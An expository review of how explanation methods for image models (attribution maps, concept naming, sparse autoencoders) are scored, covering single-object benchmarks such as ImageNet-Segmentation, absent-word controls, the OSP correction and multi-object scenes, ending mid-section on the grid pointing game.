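# Testing explanations of image models: single-object, closed-vocabulary and synthetic datasets, and whether their results carry over to open vocabularies and scenes with several objects

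## What explanation methods for image models claim, and how they are scored

Explanation methods for image models describe how a trained model works, such as which part of a photograph counted towards an answer or what image content makes one internal component respond. Engineers want these explanations because a modern image model consists of millions of learned numbers that nobody can read directly. The explanations can be wrong, and two methods can contradict each other about the same model and image, so researchers also have to score the methods. They do much of this scoring on convenient images, either photographs with one central object from a fixed list of classes or artificial pictures whose contents the experimenter chose. How far a good score on such images carries over to a crowded street, or to a word outside the list, depends on what the explanation claims and what the score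 measures.

### Models that read images and models that produce them

The simplest image model is a classifier, which returns one score for each class on a list fixed before training. PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, has twenty classes, including boat, horse and sofa.

An image-text encoder has no fixed list of labels, so users can compare an image with any phrase. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), the best-known example, turns images and phrases into lists of numbers in the same space, where matching images and phrases should lie close together. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) calls CLIP arguably the default choice for the visual part of language models that accept images, so explanations of CLIP are also relevant to many of those models.

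A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided at each step by a text prompt, until a picture is left. A text encoder, often CLIP's own (*Grounded Text-to-Image Synthesis with Attention Refocusing*, 2023), splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists enter the model at its cross-attention layers, which *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) sets out to edit.

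Cross-attention is the step at which each patch of the unfinished image draws on the words in the prompt. The model computes a "query" vector for every patch, and a "key" and a "value" vector for every token. (This "query" is unrelated to the sense introduced below.) It compares each patch with each token and rescales the results so that every patch's weights over the tokens add up to one. In the notation of *Enhancing Image Layout Control with Loss-Guided Diffusion Models* (2024), $A=\operatorname{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k})$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The patch then receives the average of the tokens' values, weighted by $A$. With the prompt "boat on lake", a patch near the middle might put 0.7 of its weight on "boat", 0.1 on "on" and 0.2 on "lake". The weights on "boat" from all the patches form a map laid out like the image. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing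 with Cross Attention Control* (2022) shows such maps for the words "bear" and "bird" at successive denoising steps. Because the weights must add up to one at every patch, every token in the prompt gets a map, even if its object doesn't appear in the picture.

### Three kinds of explanation

An attribution map is a grid of scores, the size of the image, for how much each region mattered to a model's output or how strongly it is tied to a given word. The output or word, chosen beforehand, is called the query. For example, "boat" and "person" are two different queries about the same photograph. A map is query-blind if it stays the same when the query changes.

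Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a typical way to make an attribution map for a classifier. As Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, describe it, LRP starts from the score of the queried class and passes it backwards through the network until each pixel holds a share. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

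$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to it, meaning the input's value times the weight of the connection. A unit with relevance 6 whose two inputs contributed 2 and 1 hands back 4 and 2. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the pixel scores add up to the classifier's original score. (Practical versions add a constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero, and then the sum no longer comes out exactly.)

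For diffusion models, researchers often use cross-attention maps as explanations. *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (2025) averages the maps over the network's blocks and interprets the result as showing where a text concept lies in the image. This claims more than the maps support, because an attention weight measures how strongly a patch attended to a word at one step of the computation and doesn't show what the image would have looked like without the word.

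Another family of methods names a model's internal units. *LINE* (2026) defines the task as finding a function that assigns a text description to each of the $D$ dimensions of a layer. Network Dissection, which *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes as perhaps the first automated method for this, uses Broden, a dataset in which annotators labelled every pixel. It finds the image regions where a unit responds strongly and names the unit after the labelled concept, such as "wheel", that overlaps most with those regions. It can therefore only use names that are in Broden. Later methods such as MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect have a language model write a free description of the images that activate the unit most. Both kinds of explanation are claims about a component across many images, whereas an attribution map concerns one image and one query.

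A single unit may respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to name. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to address this problem. An SAE is a small network attached to a trained model. Its encoder turns the $d$ numbers from one layer into a longer list of $\omega=d\cdot\varepsilon$ numbers, called latents, and its decoder rebuilds the original $d$ numbers from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with as few active latents as possible. With $d=1{,}000$ and an expansion factor $\varepsilon=8$, there are 8,000 latents, of which only a small fraction should be active for any one image. The hope is that each latent stands for one concept. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives a range of expansion factors from 2 to over 100. An SAE can have more than 100,000 latents, too many to name by hand, so researchers usually collect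 inputs that activate the same latent and ask a language model what they have in common. The names can therefore cover only what appears in the collected inputs.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that SAEs suit interpretation and control better than the raw features do. Researchers have applied SAEs widely. *ESSI* (2026) lists work on CLIP, text-prompt embeddings and the inner layers of SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model.

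These families overlap in practice. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) names both the ordinary channels of a classifier and the SAE features of CLIP. *CFM* (2026) runs an SAE on each patch of an image separately, so a latent has a location as well as a name and can be checked against a drawn outline, like an attribution map.

### Scoring by overlap

Most such checks need a ground truth, the answer used to score the explanation. The most common measure for comparing two regions is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area two masks share by the area covered by at least one of them.

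For example, a person might outline a boat that fills 20 of the 100 cells in a photograph. An attribution map for the query "boat" gives every cell a score, so the tester has to choose a threshold to turn the map into a mask. If 30 cells score above the threshold and 15 of them fall on the boat, the two masks together cover 20 + 30 − 15 = 35 cells. The IoU is the overlap divided by this total, 15/35, or about 0.43. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The mIoU is the mean IoU over many masks, so a second photograph with an IoU of 0.21 would give an mIoU of 0.32 for the two.

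The choice of threshold warrants some caution because it affects the score. Raising it until 16 cells remain, 14 of them on the boat, changes the same map's score to 14/22, or 0.64. A cruder measure, the pointing game, needs no threshold. A map passes if its highest-scoring point lies inside the outlined region, even if most of its highlighted area lies elsewhere.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

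Overlap with a person's outline measures how well the map agrees with that person, not whether it shows what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), written about language models, supplies the usual terms for this distinction. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning, and it can be either one without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers working with text often quantify plausibility by comparing a model's highlighted words with those that human annotators marked, which is the same test as comparing a map with the outline of the boat.

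Bach and colleagues found a classifier that apparently recognises boats by the water. It was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the local textures of an image statistically and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. They compared it with a deep neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007. The two did about equally well on boats, with an average precision (a measure that rewards ranking true boats above everything else) of 77.20% for the network and 70.88% for the Fisher vector model. In the LRP maps, most of the relevance lay on the boat for the network, but on the water below it for the Fisher vector model. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, tested both models on a picture of a shipwreck on land. The outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat" in the network, while the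 Fisher vector model labelled the picture "aeroplane".

The Fisher vector model's map scores badly against the outline of the boat because the map highlights the water. But the map is right about the model, which relies on the water to recognize the boat. A method that outlined the hull would have scored far better, but it would have misled its users about how the model works.

The evidence that the water map is faithful for boats consists of the heatmaps, their average over many images, and the shipwreck. Bach and colleagues expected the model to do much worse on boats out of the water, but they did not assemble a test set of such boats. The evidence is stronger for the same classifier's behaviour on horses, where the relevance fell on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the Fisher vector model's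 decision weakened considerably, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". The Ferrari photographs with and without the tag form a counterfactual pair, two images meant to differ in exactly one object or attribute. This test did not require anyone to judge where a horse is in an image.

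Bach and colleagues also used the annotated boxes of PASCAL VOC to measure how much a classifier relies on context. They divided the average relevance per pixel outside an object's box by the average inside it, so averages of 0.6 outside and 0.2 inside give a ratio of 3. Someone grading explanations by their overlap with the boxes would instead treat a high ratio as a fault in the explanation. The boxes alone can't show which interpretation is right, so reading the ratio as reliance on context requires separate evidence that the maps are faithful. Bach and colleagues gave some evidence of this by showing that the classifier's score fell faster when they replaced the regions with the highest relevance with random content than when they replaced regions in random order.

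*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. For example, a test that replaces part of an image assumes that the classifier reacts to the missing content and not to how unusual the replacement looks.

### How researchers score against a dataset

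*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed measures for evaluating explanations without a study of human users. It collected 362 works that propose such a measure or a variant of one, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 works, scores explanations against a dataset's ground truth. The second largest, with 75, uses the explanation to guide changes to the input, much as Bach and colleagues did. The counts cover text, graphs and tables as well as images. They include only works that propose a measure, so they give little indication of how often others used it.

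Dembinsky and colleagues divide the 119 works by the source of their ground truth. In 69 works it comes from human annotation. Either people mark the features they consider relevant, or the testers reuse masks and boxes drawn for another purpose. According to the review, comparing an explanation with these annotations measures plausibility. The other 50 works use synthetic datasets, built so that the experimenter controls which features determine the label. Comparison with this ground truth can measure fidelity, the review's word for faithfulness. *Analyzing Classifiers* is among the 69, listed under the date of its conference version.

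Much as in the boat example, testers then compute IoU, run the pointing game, or measure the share of the attribution that falls on the features known to matter. For concept-based explanations, they use images labeled with the concepts they contain.

Both halves of the group assume, as Dembinsky and colleagues state plainly, that a model that predicts accurately does so for the intended reason. The boat classifier is a counterexample. They also pass on Fan and colleagues' precaution of scoring only images that the model classifies correctly and with sufficient confidence. This would not have helped here, because the Fisher vector model predicted "boat" with high confidence. Synthetic data makes this assumption safer, because its makers can try to leave only one way to predict the label from the image. The review adds that they do not always succeed, and if a model finds a second way, a faithful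 explanation will look wrong.

The review also warns that a trivial map that always highlights the centre of the image can score well against human annotations. It notes that most explanation methods were developed for classifiers, and suggests that the measures could in principle be used for generative models with some adaptation.

### One object, a fixed vocabulary, synthetic images

The datasets behind these scores tend to be narrow in one or more of three ways.

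Many images contain a single object, as in ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of photographs with masks that usually cover one central object. If a photograph shows only a boat, a map that ignores the query and highlights whatever is in the foreground will score well for "boat". If there is also a dog on the quay, the map has to change with the query to score well for both "boat" and "dog". Scenes with several objects also raise the problem of binding attributes and relations to the right object, as in "a red cube beside a blue ball".

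The vocabulary is often closed, which limits what can be queried, found or scored to a fixed list of classes or concepts. An open vocabulary allows any word or phrase, including one for something that is not in the image. A test with such a query is an absent-word control, and a good method should score low on it.

And the image itself may be synthetic: rendered, pasted together or generated, so that the experimenter knows or controls what it contains.

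These restrictions are independent. A photograph of a single boat is natural but has one object, while a computer rendering of thirty blocks is synthetic but crowded. The tester chooses the vocabulary separately, and can have CLIP compare the photograph with any phrase or allow only eight block names for the rendering. So when a method does well on photographs of single objects and badly on rendered scenes with ten, both the type of image and the number of objects have changed, and the tester cannot tell from the scores alone which change caused the drop.

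## Images with one central object

Many tests of attribution maps use photographs that show one thing, such as a boat or a dog. When the map for "boat" matches the outline of the boat, it is tempting to conclude that the map explains the model's score for "boat". This conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The map for "boat" overlaps strongly with the outline that a person drew around the boat.
2. A map can only overlap that strongly if the method has found what the query names.
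3. If the method has found what the query names, the map shows what the model's score for that query depended on.

There is little dispute about the overlap between the explanation and the boat, because it is measured. But an explanation that finds the boat doesn't necessarily show what the model used. For the classifier that recognised boats by the water, an explanation highlighting the boat would be plausible but not faithful. A photograph with only one object creates a separate problem. Finding the object and answering the query are then the same task, so a method that only finds the object gets full marks for answering the query.

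Suppose a method marks every object perfectly, whatever the query. If the only object is a boat of 20 cells, the map matches the boat's mask and the IoU is 1. If there is also a dog of the same size on the quay, the map covers 40 cells and shares 20 of them with the boat, so the IoU for "boat" is 20/40, or 1/2. With $k$ objects of equal size, it is $1/k$.

The objects don't even need to be the same size, as long as the tester asks for each of them in turn. If they have areas $a_1,\dots,a_k$ and don't overlap, the average IoU over the $k$ queries is

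$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{a_i}{a_1+\dots+a_k}=\frac{1}{k}$$

Object size strongly affects the score if the tester only asks for the largest object. If an image contains a boat of 36 cells and a dog of 4, the same query-blind map has an IoU of 0.9 for "boat" and 0.1 for "dog". A dataset with one mask per photograph, drawn around the most prominent object, would produce only the score of 0.9.

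### ImageNet-Segmentation and ConceptAttention

ImageNet-Segmentation is a common benchmark of this kind. It has 4,276 photographs from 445 categories, with masks that Guillaumin, Küttel and Ferrari published in 2014. In *ConceptAttention* (2025), Helbling, Meral and colleagues used it to compare their method with eleven others. They chose it partly because single-object photographs let them include methods that produce only one map per image and can't respond to a class name.

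ConceptAttention makes maps from Flux, a text-to-image diffusion model without separate cross-attention layers. Flux puts image patches and prompt tokens into one sequence, and in the layers ConceptAttention uses, every patch and token attends to all the others. This makes the usual attention maps awkward as explanations. They exist only for words in the prompt, and adding a word changes the picture.

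ConceptAttention avoids this by adding a second list of words, the concepts, that can read from the image without affecting it. A text encoder turns each concept, such as "dog" or "sky", into a vector. At each layer, the method passes these vectors through the same learned projections that Flux applies to prompt tokens, and lets them attend to the image patches and to each other. The patches and the prompt tokens ignore them. Every patch $x$ and every concept $c$ leaves the attention step with an output vector, $o_x$ or $o_c$, and the map compares the two:

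$$\phi(o_x,o_c)=\operatorname{softmax}(o_x o_c^{\top})$$

At each patch, the concepts' shares add up to one, as shares do in ordinary cross-attention. If a patch has dot products of 2 with "dog", 1 with "grass" and 0 with "sky", the shares are about 0.67 for "dog", 0.24 for "grass" and 0.09 for "sky". The shares for "dog" at all the patches form the map for "dog", which Helbling and colleagues average over the last ten of Flux's eighteen layers of this type. To explain a real photograph, they encode it, add noise up to the middle of the denoising schedule (which gave the best scores), and run it through the model.

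Both design choices raise the score. On ImageNet-Segmentation, ConceptAttention reaches 71.04 mIoU (out of 100), compared with 59.90 for Flux's ordinary cross-attention maps. ConceptAttention's score falls to 61.96 if the concepts can't attend to each other. Helbling and colleagues suspect that attention between the concepts pushes their vectors apart and keeps them from becoming redundant.

The table gives mIoU for some of the methods on ImageNet-Segmentation and PASCAL VOC 2012. Helbling and colleagues took 930 single-class photographs and a larger multi-class split from PASCAL VOC.

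| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | PASCAL VOC, single class | PASCAL VOC, multi-class split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO attention | DINO | 69.44 | 64.33 | – |
| GradCAM | CLIP | 40.82 | 44.90 | – |
| Attention rollout | CLIP | 55.42 | 51.26 | – |
| TransInterp | CLIP | 61.95 | 57.08 | – |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.50 | 56.24 | 38.10 |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.56 | 55.95 | 10.97 |
| Flux cross-attention | Flux | 59.90 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
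| ConceptAttention | Flux | 71.04 | 76.45 | 51.39 |

DINO is an image model trained without labels or captions, and its attention map takes no query. On ImageNet-Segmentation, it still scores higher than nearly all the methods that use one. It comes within two points of ConceptAttention. It beats TransInterp, the best of the CLIP-based methods, by more than seven points, and GradCAM, which weights a layer's activations by their effect on the queried score, by almost 29.

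DINO probably scores well partly because it is a different model from CLIP and may have learned sharper outlines. But attention rollout, which runs on CLIP, also scores almost 15 points more than GradCAM. It too ignores the query, since it only multiplies the attention weights from layer to layer.

ConceptAttention takes a query, but its score of 71.04 gives little evidence that the query matters. For each photograph, Helbling and colleagues assumed that the class was known and shortened it to a single token ("Maltese dog" became "dog"). They compared this token with a fixed set of background concepts, such as "background", "grass" and "sky", and counted a patch as part of the object if its score was above the map's mean. So "dog" only had to score higher than words for the background. On a photograph of a dog, "cat" might also score higher than "grass" over the dog's body. Helbling and colleagues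 did not test words for absent objects, so their single-object scores don't show whether this happens.

The multi-class split is more informative. On the single-class photographs, TextSpan, DAAM and Flux's cross-attention are within 1.5 points of each other, which is too close to choose between them. On the multi-class split, their scores span 27 points. ConceptAttention stays ahead there with 51.39, which is much better evidence than its single-class result that it can separate one class from another.

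The size of each method's drop is harder to interpret because the scoring rule changed along with the photographs. On the multi-class split, Helbling and colleagues assigned each patch to the concept with the highest score instead of using a threshold. This rule penalises any method whose scores for different words are not on the same scale, even if each map has the right shape. The split also probably includes the 930 photographs with a single class, since its total of 1,449 matches the full PASCAL VOC 2012 segmentation validation set.

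### Asking for something that is not there

The simplest way to test whether a map depends on the query is to change the query. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) ran an absent-word control of this kind on ImageNet-Segmentation. They used five attribution methods and three models to make one map for the class in the photograph and another for a class absent from it.

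The table shows the mIoU of the unmodified methods and the gap between present and absent words. The last column shows their scores for present words on MS COCO, whose everyday scenes often contain several objects. SigLIP is an image-text encoder similar to CLIP.

| Method and model | Present word | Absent word | Gap | Present word, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 65.71 | 59.49 | 6.22 | 43.58 |
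| LeGrad, CLIP | 58.66 | 40.88 | 17.78 | 59.40 |
| AttentionCAM, SigLIP | 50.01 | 40.00 | 10.01 | 45.68 |
| LeGrad, SigLIP | 49.51 | 37.27 | 12.24 | 47.30 |
| CheferCAM, CLIP | 48.71 | 44.88 | 3.83 | 45.36 |
| GradCAM, CLIP | 44.68 | 33.83 | 10.85 | 46.98 |
| AttentionCAM, CLIP | 40.14 | 33.34 | 6.80 | 44.65 |
| GradCAM, SigLIP | 38.69 | 34.78 | 3.91 | 37.69 |
| CheferCAM, SigLIP | 37.66 | 36.65 | 1.01 | 39.92 |

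Bilgiç and colleagues don't state which mask they used for the scores in the absent-word column. It is almost certainly the mask of the object in the photograph, so an absent-word score measures, for example, how well the map for "cat" outlines a dog. An empty mask would be the natural right answer for an absent word, but the scores rule it out. No map can overlap an empty mask, so the mean could not exceed 50 even if it also counted how well the two backgrounds match, and DAAM gets 59.49. DAAM's mean average precision of 86.39 for absent words would also make no sense if there were nothing to find.

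By that measure, DAAM, which averages a diffusion model's cross-attention maps, outlines the dog nearly as well for "cat" as for "dog". Of the nine methods, it ranks first for present words but sixth by the gap. LeGrad on CLIP, which measures how sensitive the queried score is to the attention maps in each layer, scores seven points lower than DAAM for present words, but its gap is almost three times as large. Choosing a method by its single-object score would therefore favour DAAM, even though LeGrad's maps depend more on the word.

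DAAM explains Stable Diffusion 2 and LeGrad explains CLIP, so the reversal could be due mostly to the models rather than the methods. But a reversal also occurs within CLIP, where CheferCAM beats GradCAM by four points for present words but has a gap only about a third as large as GradCAM's.

The COCO scores suggest that the gap predicts performance on scenes with several objects better than the present-word score does. The four combinations with the widest gaps on ImageNet-Segmentation are also the four best on COCO, in the same order, while DAAM drops from first place on the present-word score to seventh on COCO. Across all nine combinations, the rank correlation with the COCO scores is about 0.87 for the gap and 0.55 for the present-word score. However, nine combinations of a few methods and models are a small sample, and COCO differs from ImageNet in more than the number of objects. Some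 unmodified absent-word scores also differ between the paper's tables (CheferCAM on CLIP has 44.88 in one and 51.90 in another), but those of the top four do not.

Bilgiç and colleagues put more weight on another measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where DAAM again leads LeGrad on CLIP, 83.07 to 79.62. The AUROC is the chance that a random cell on the object in the present-word map scores higher than a random cell that should be dark, with ties counting half. The cells that should be dark are pooled from the background of the present-word map and the whole of the absent-word map.

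A map that ignores the query can still get a high AUROC. Suppose the object fills 20 of 100 cells, and a method marks exactly those 20 for both words. Across the two maps, 80 + 100 = 180 cells should be dark. The object's cells score higher than 160 of them and tie with the other 20. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (160 + 10)/180, or 94%, which is higher than any in the paper. If the object fills half the image, the figure is still 83%. The AUROC depends on both the quality of the outline and the response to the query, so it can't replace the gap as a test of the response to the query.

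### Why a map for "cat" can mark a dog

Bilgiç and colleagues trace the problem to the geometry of the text embeddings, the vectors into which a model like CLIP turns phrases. They scale all embeddings to length 1, so that the similarity of two phrases is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between their vectors. Let $A$ be the class in the photograph and $B$ the absent one. Any vector can be split into a part along another vector and a part perpendicular to it:

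$$a_B=\cos(\theta)\,a_A+a_{B\perp A}$$

Now assume that the attribution map $V$ is linear in the text embedding, which means that the map for a sum of vectors is the sum of their maps. Then

$$V_B=\cos(\theta)\,V_A+V_{B\perp A}$$

The map for "cat" contains a fainter copy of the map for "dog", which Bilgiç and colleagues call a ghost signal. The copy disappears only if the embeddings of the two words are perpendicular. They compared the embeddings of all 499,500 pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet class names and found a mean cosine of 0.5925 and a median of 0.6082. The minimum was 0.0967, so no pair was perpendicular.

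The lemma is correct, but it does not constrain the second term, the map of the perpendicular part. At a cosine of 0.6 this part has length $\sqrt{1-0.36}=0.8$, which is longer than the parallel part, and its map could cancel the ghost as easily as strengthen it. Linearity is also only approximate for some of the methods. CheferCAM and AttentionCAM set negative values to zero, CheferCAM also multiplies matrices across layers, and DAAM's attention weights go through a softmax. Bilgiç and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a linear approximation is good enough for small changes to the embedding.

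In their own measurements, the cosine between the present and the absent word correlates with the amount of attribution in the absent word's map. The correlations run from 0.18 for CheferCAM to 0.35 for GradCAM, far too strong to be chance in a sample of that size. The effect is modest, though, since squaring these correlations shows that the cosine accounts for only 3% to 12% of the variation between maps.

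The ghost may also not be an error. CLIP's similarity score is linear in the text embedding, so by the same algebra the photograph's score for "cat" contains a share of its score for "dog". If the dog's fur raises CLIP's score for "cat", a faithful map for "cat" should mark the fur, just as the boat classifier's map marked the water. The absent-word control is therefore a good test of whether the map responds to the query, but to attribute a bad result to the method, one would also have to check how strongly the model itself responds to the absent word.

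### The proposed correction

*Disentangling Hallucinations* proposes a correction, Orthogonal Semantic Projection (OSP), which removes what the query shares with related concepts before making the map. In the main experiments, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, listed forty related concepts for each class: fifteen things that look similar, fifteen that tend to appear in the same photographs, and ten broader or narrower terms. OSP drops those that are too close to the query, since subtracting a near-synonym would leave almost nothing. It then picks the concept most aligned with the query vector, removes what the two have in common, and repeats this with the remainder for a set number of rounds. The final vector, which is perpendicular to every concept picked, replaces the query. If "dog" was one of those concepts and the map is linear, the map for "cat" no longer contains the false highlight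 on the dog.

In practice, the maps for absent words hardly fade. Averaged over the nine combinations, OSP raises the score for present words from 48.20 to 51.61, while the score for absent words goes from 40.12 to 40.27, so the gap widens because the outlines for present words improve. DAAM's absent-word score falls by less than half a point, to 59.03. With a list of only ImageNet class names, the average for absent words falls from 42.09 to 41.02. Bilgiç and colleagues chose the settings for each combination through a search on twenty images that favored a wider gap, so some widening was to be expected.

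OSP replaces the query with a different vector, so the new map may not explain the model's score for the original query. A perturbation test provides some evidence that it does. Bilgiç and colleagues revealed or blurred pixels in order of their attribution and tracked CLIP's score for the original query. With a good map, the score rises quickly as the top pixels are revealed and falls quickly as they are blurred. OSP increased the difference between the two curves from 3.96 to 5.08 for GradCAM and from 0.59 to 2.60 for AttentionCAM. The difference increased slightly for CheferCAM and stayed the same for LeGrad.

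Their user study gets closer to the original question because it asked people to work out the query from the map. Two hundred participants looked at attribution maps for photographs from PASCAL VOC and COCO that each contained at least two different objects. Without being told the query word, they had to say whether the model was focusing on one object, the other, or neither. If the maps didn't depend on the query, participants could only guess. They were right more often with OSP than without it, and the difference was statistically significant (F(1,1950) = 149.8, p < 0.001). They were also more confident and trusted the maps more.

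The user study's setup favored OSP, however, because the list of concepts to subtract held only the two objects in the photograph and one absent object. This gave OSP the names of the objects that participants had to tell apart. Someone using it on new photographs would have to supply those names or rely on a longer and less precise list.

### Several objects under one label

The arithmetic at the start of this section assumed that each photograph contains only one object. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but the photograph can contain several objects.

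Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, asked people to check candidate labels for 24,889 of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. They left out photographs on which a group of models all agreed with the original label. About 29% of the photographs they re-annotated had several objects, or an object that several synonymous labels fit. Most photographs of a desktop computer also showed a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Someone who picked one of the valid labels for such a photograph at random would match ImageNet's label, "desktop computer", only about 30% of the time.

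*Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021), cited in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), set out to replace single labels for whole images with multiple labels tied to locations. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) used the labels from Beyer and colleagues to estimate that around 16% of validation photographs have more than one valid label. It found about 48% for ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in a similar way to ImageNet.

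In the most thorough attempt, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabelled ImageNet's whole validation set by marking the objects that stand out at first glance. The paper reports that 33.3% of the photographs have more than one valid label, 3.8% show nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and about 12% of the original labels are wrong. One photograph that ImageNet labels "computer mouse" now has eight labels, including keyboard, phone and desk. An earlier paper, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), covered 625 of the classes and estimated that roughly 40% of photographs have more than one valid label.

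These percentages are not the share of photographs with several objects, because a single object, such as a woollen cardigan, can carry two labels. Conversely, two dogs of the same breed share one label, and objects outside the 1,000 classes get none. The rates also depend on how thoroughly the annotators look, which helps to explain why they vary so much.

They don't transfer directly to ImageNet-Segmentation either. Bilgiç and colleagues describe its photographs as part of the validation set, but the 4,276 photographs selected for segmentation may well be less cluttered than the rest. When a second object does appear, a map that marks everything loses some points, so the benchmark may penalise query-blind methods slightly more than the idealised case of one object per image would. DINO's score of 69.44 suggests that the difference is small.

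The new labels could also make ImageNet a better test. Volkov and colleagues drew 96,051 boxes around the objects they labelled. A tester could request a map for the mouse and then one for the keyboard in the same photograph, and use the boxes to check whether the highlighted area moves from one to the other.

### What a single-object test is good for

Single-object photographs are still useful because they are the only fair way to compare methods that take a query with methods that don't, which is the reason Helbling and colleagues give for using them. This comparison showed that DINO's attention beats most of the CLIP-based maps. Helbling and colleagues also asked whether an image generator's internal representations are useful for segmentation, and for that purpose an accurate outline is a good result in itself.

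A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts first and derives the class from them. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) raises the mIoU of its maps on ImageNet from 57.14 to 60.22, but notes that accurate object segmentation is not enough to make such a model reliable.

Failing this test is more conclusive than passing it. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) examined patch decoding, a popular shortcut for vision transformers. These models keep one vector for each patch of the image and usually an extra one, the class token, from which they compute their answer. Patch decoding applies that final computation to each patch's vector instead and treats the results as a map. The paper measured how often patches on the object scored higher on average than those on the background, using PartImageNet++, a set of ImageNet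 photographs with outlined objects. They did so in 98.4% of the photographs for a standard classifier, ViT-B/16, but in only 2.0% for CLIP with the same architecture. The figure was below 23% for all 26 image-text encoders tested.

If a map for "elephant" highlights the grass more than the elephant, the method used to read the model has already failed, and a harder test with a zebra in the background is unnecessary. The model itself may be fine. Schaffer and colleagues prove that a small artificial transformer can give the same optimal answers whether its patch scores favour the object, favour the background, or don't distinguish between them.

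A method that can't find a lone object is unlikely to find the right one among several. A merely low score is weaker evidence that a method will do badly on such scenes. In the tests by Bilgiç and colleagues, GradCAM on CLIP ranked sixth of nine on ImageNet-Segmentation but third on COCO. Low scores can also come from the settings. DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2 scored 65.71 on ImageNet-Segmentation in the tests by Bilgiç and colleagues, who tuned the threshold for each method, and 47.62 in those by Helbling and colleagues, who thresholded every map at its mean. The two teams also prepared the photographs differently for the diffusion model. The 18-point difference is larger than most of the differences between methods in either paper.

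## Scenes with several objects

In a photograph of a boat with a dog on the quay, the queries "boat" and "dog" have different right answers, so a map that doesn't depend on the query can't do well on both. This is the main reason to test on scenes with several objects. A second object also brings difficulties that have little to do with the query.

### What a second object adds

Objects can overlap. Suppose a boat covers 30 cells and a person sitting in it covers 10 of them. A map that marks all 30 cells has an IoU of 1 if the annotator counted the person as part of the boat, and 0.67 (20/30) if not.

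Objects also differ in size, and the same error lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. A map that extends one cell past every side of a 10-by-10 object covers 144 cells, so its IoU is 100/144, or 0.69. The same error around a 2-by-2 object gives an IoU of 4/16, or 0.25.

Counting is harder to check with a map. If the query is "three dogs", a map that marks all three doesn't show whether the model counted them or only detected dogs. In an image with two dogs, if one is enough for the label "dog", removing either one doesn't change the score. Someone who removed them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered.

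A map, being a grid of scores, cannot represent relations between objects. "The dog is left of the boat" and "the boat is left of the dog" concern the same two regions, and no cell in the grid corresponds to "left of".

A test of binding can use the phrase "a red cube beside a blue ball" and two pictures, one that fits it and one with a blue cube beside a red ball. Both pictures contain red, blue, a cube and a ball. A model that only checks for these four things gives both pictures the same score, while a model that binds colours to shapes scores the first one higher. A map for "red" that marks the cube in the first picture can't show which kind of model it is, because a simple detector of red would produce the same map. The tester has to compare the model's scores for the two pictures.

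### Pointing, use and combination

People can want three things from an explanation of a scene with several objects, and they often confuse them. The explanation can point to the object that the query names, show that the model used that object, or show how the model combined the objects, for example whether it needed both or either would have been enough.

The boat classifier that relied on water shows how pointing and use come apart. Use and combination come apart too. Imagine two classifiers with these outputs:

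| Objects in the picture | Classifier that needs both | Classifier that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and boat | 1 | 1 |
| Dog only | 0 | 1 |
| Boat only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Both classifiers return 1 for the photograph with the dog and the boat. An attribution method that divides this score between the two objects and treats them alike gives each 1/2 for either classifier, so the maps are identical even though the classifiers use different rules.

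Removing one object at a time distinguishes the classifiers, because the score of the one that needs both objects falls to 0 each time, while the other's score doesn't change. But a tester who takes "no change" to mean "not used" will wrongly conclude that the second classifier didn't use the animals and boats in the picture. The tester needs all four pictures to work out the rule.

### The grid pointing game

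Böhle, Fritz and Schiele devised a cheap way to get several objects into one image in 2021. In their grid pointing game, the tester tiles photographs of different classes into a grid, usually two by two, and requests a map for one of the classes. The score for cell $i$ is the share of all positive attribution that falls in it:

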